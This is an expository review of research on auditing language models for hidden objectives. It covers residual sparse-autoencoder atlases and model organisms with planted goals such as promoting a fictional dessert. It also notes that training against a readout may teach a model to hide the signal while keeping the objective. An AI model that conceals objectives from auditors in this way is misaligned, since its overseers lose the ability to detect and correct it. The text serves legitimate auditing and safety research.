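Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, look for what distinguishes a model from its peers. They train a sparse autoencoder on four models at once, so that each feature has a direction in every one of them. To audit a fifth model, they run all five on the same text and fit a linear map D that predicts the new model's activation h from the shared feature strengths z. The part that remains is

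r = h − Dz.

They then train a second sparse autoencoder on r alone. r should contain little of what all five models share, such as grammar or chat format, so features specific to the new model should stand out.

To test their method, researchers planted three objectives in versions of Mistral and Qwen, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. The objectives were to advertise a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to defend Ptolemy's astronomy and to promote the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The researchers ranked features by how much more active each was in replies that showed the objective than in control replies. With their method, a feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best such feature ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th with a crosscoder, a dictionary of features shared by two models.

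The advantage is smaller in practice than it looks from the ranks, because anyone who read the top dozen features would have found the objective with any of the three methods. The ranking also required replies in which the objective was already visible. An auditor who had such replies could read them and notice that the model keeps recommending the same dessert.

When Wu and Che suppressed the six highest-ranked directions throughout the reply, the planted behaviour fell from 100% to zero. Suppressing them only while the model read the prompt had no effect. The directions may therefore represent the dessert as the model writes about it, rather than an aim it already had. Wu and Che also note that the suppression can make replies generic. A harder test would rank the directions using only activations from the prompt, or from replies in which the model had the objective but no opportunity to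 act on it.

The researchers acknowledge that the method would also miss any objective that all the reference models share, because it would count as normal and never appear in r. Models trained in similar ways could easily acquire similar unintended goals.

### Are planted objectives easier to read?

The relevance of these findings depends on whether planted objectives resemble those that might arise by accident. There is good reason to think planted objectives are easier to find. Planting usually involves brief training on a single theme, which may leave a strong trace in the model's activations even on unrelated text. An accidental objective might develop gradually alongside the model's ordinary skills, and researchers might have no otherwise identical model without it for comparison.

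Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measured these traces in *How to Train Your Model Organism*. They ran each organism and its original model on unrelated web pages, subtracted one model's average activations from the other's, and used Patchscopes to turn the difference into words. If many of the words concern the planted behaviour, training has left a trace of it. Organisms trained on synthetic documents about baking a cake scored 75–78% on a scale where 100% means no such trace. In a set of organisms with planted biases in medical decisions, every training method without added chat data scored at least 98.9%, so narrow training doesn't always leave an obvious trace.

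They also found that training can make an objective harder to read by damaging the model. When they converted middle-layer activations directly into scores for the next token, they could read more about the planted quirk in organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76 across 19 small organisms). Among the medical organisms, a planted racial bias was easier to read in those that had kept more medical knowledge (0.49), but a gender bias was harder to read in those that had kept more of their ability to hold a conversation (−0.40).

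These are correlations, as Wang, Bau and Wallace stress, and the training methods differed in many ways at once. But they are enough to reject a fixed correction such as "planted objectives are twice as easy to find". A success rate on one model organism depends on both the method and how the organism was trained, so the same method may do better or worse on another organism with an equally strong quirk. Monitoring could add a further difference, because training a model against a readout may teach it to hide the signal while keeping the objective.

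There is little evidence from models in which no objective was deliberately planted. Wu and Che applied their method to the ordinary version of Qwen and found features for restrictions on the media and emergency powers that they could not explain using the four reference models. Suppressing these features lowered the share of answers on social issues that emphasised law and order from 100% to 42%, with no effect on 100 unrelated prompts. But there is no known objective to check these findings against, and a different set of reference models might have made the features look normal.

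The clearest confirmed case concerns a training fault rather than a goal. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the descriptions for a reply in Russian, they found references to Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. They guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples in the data.
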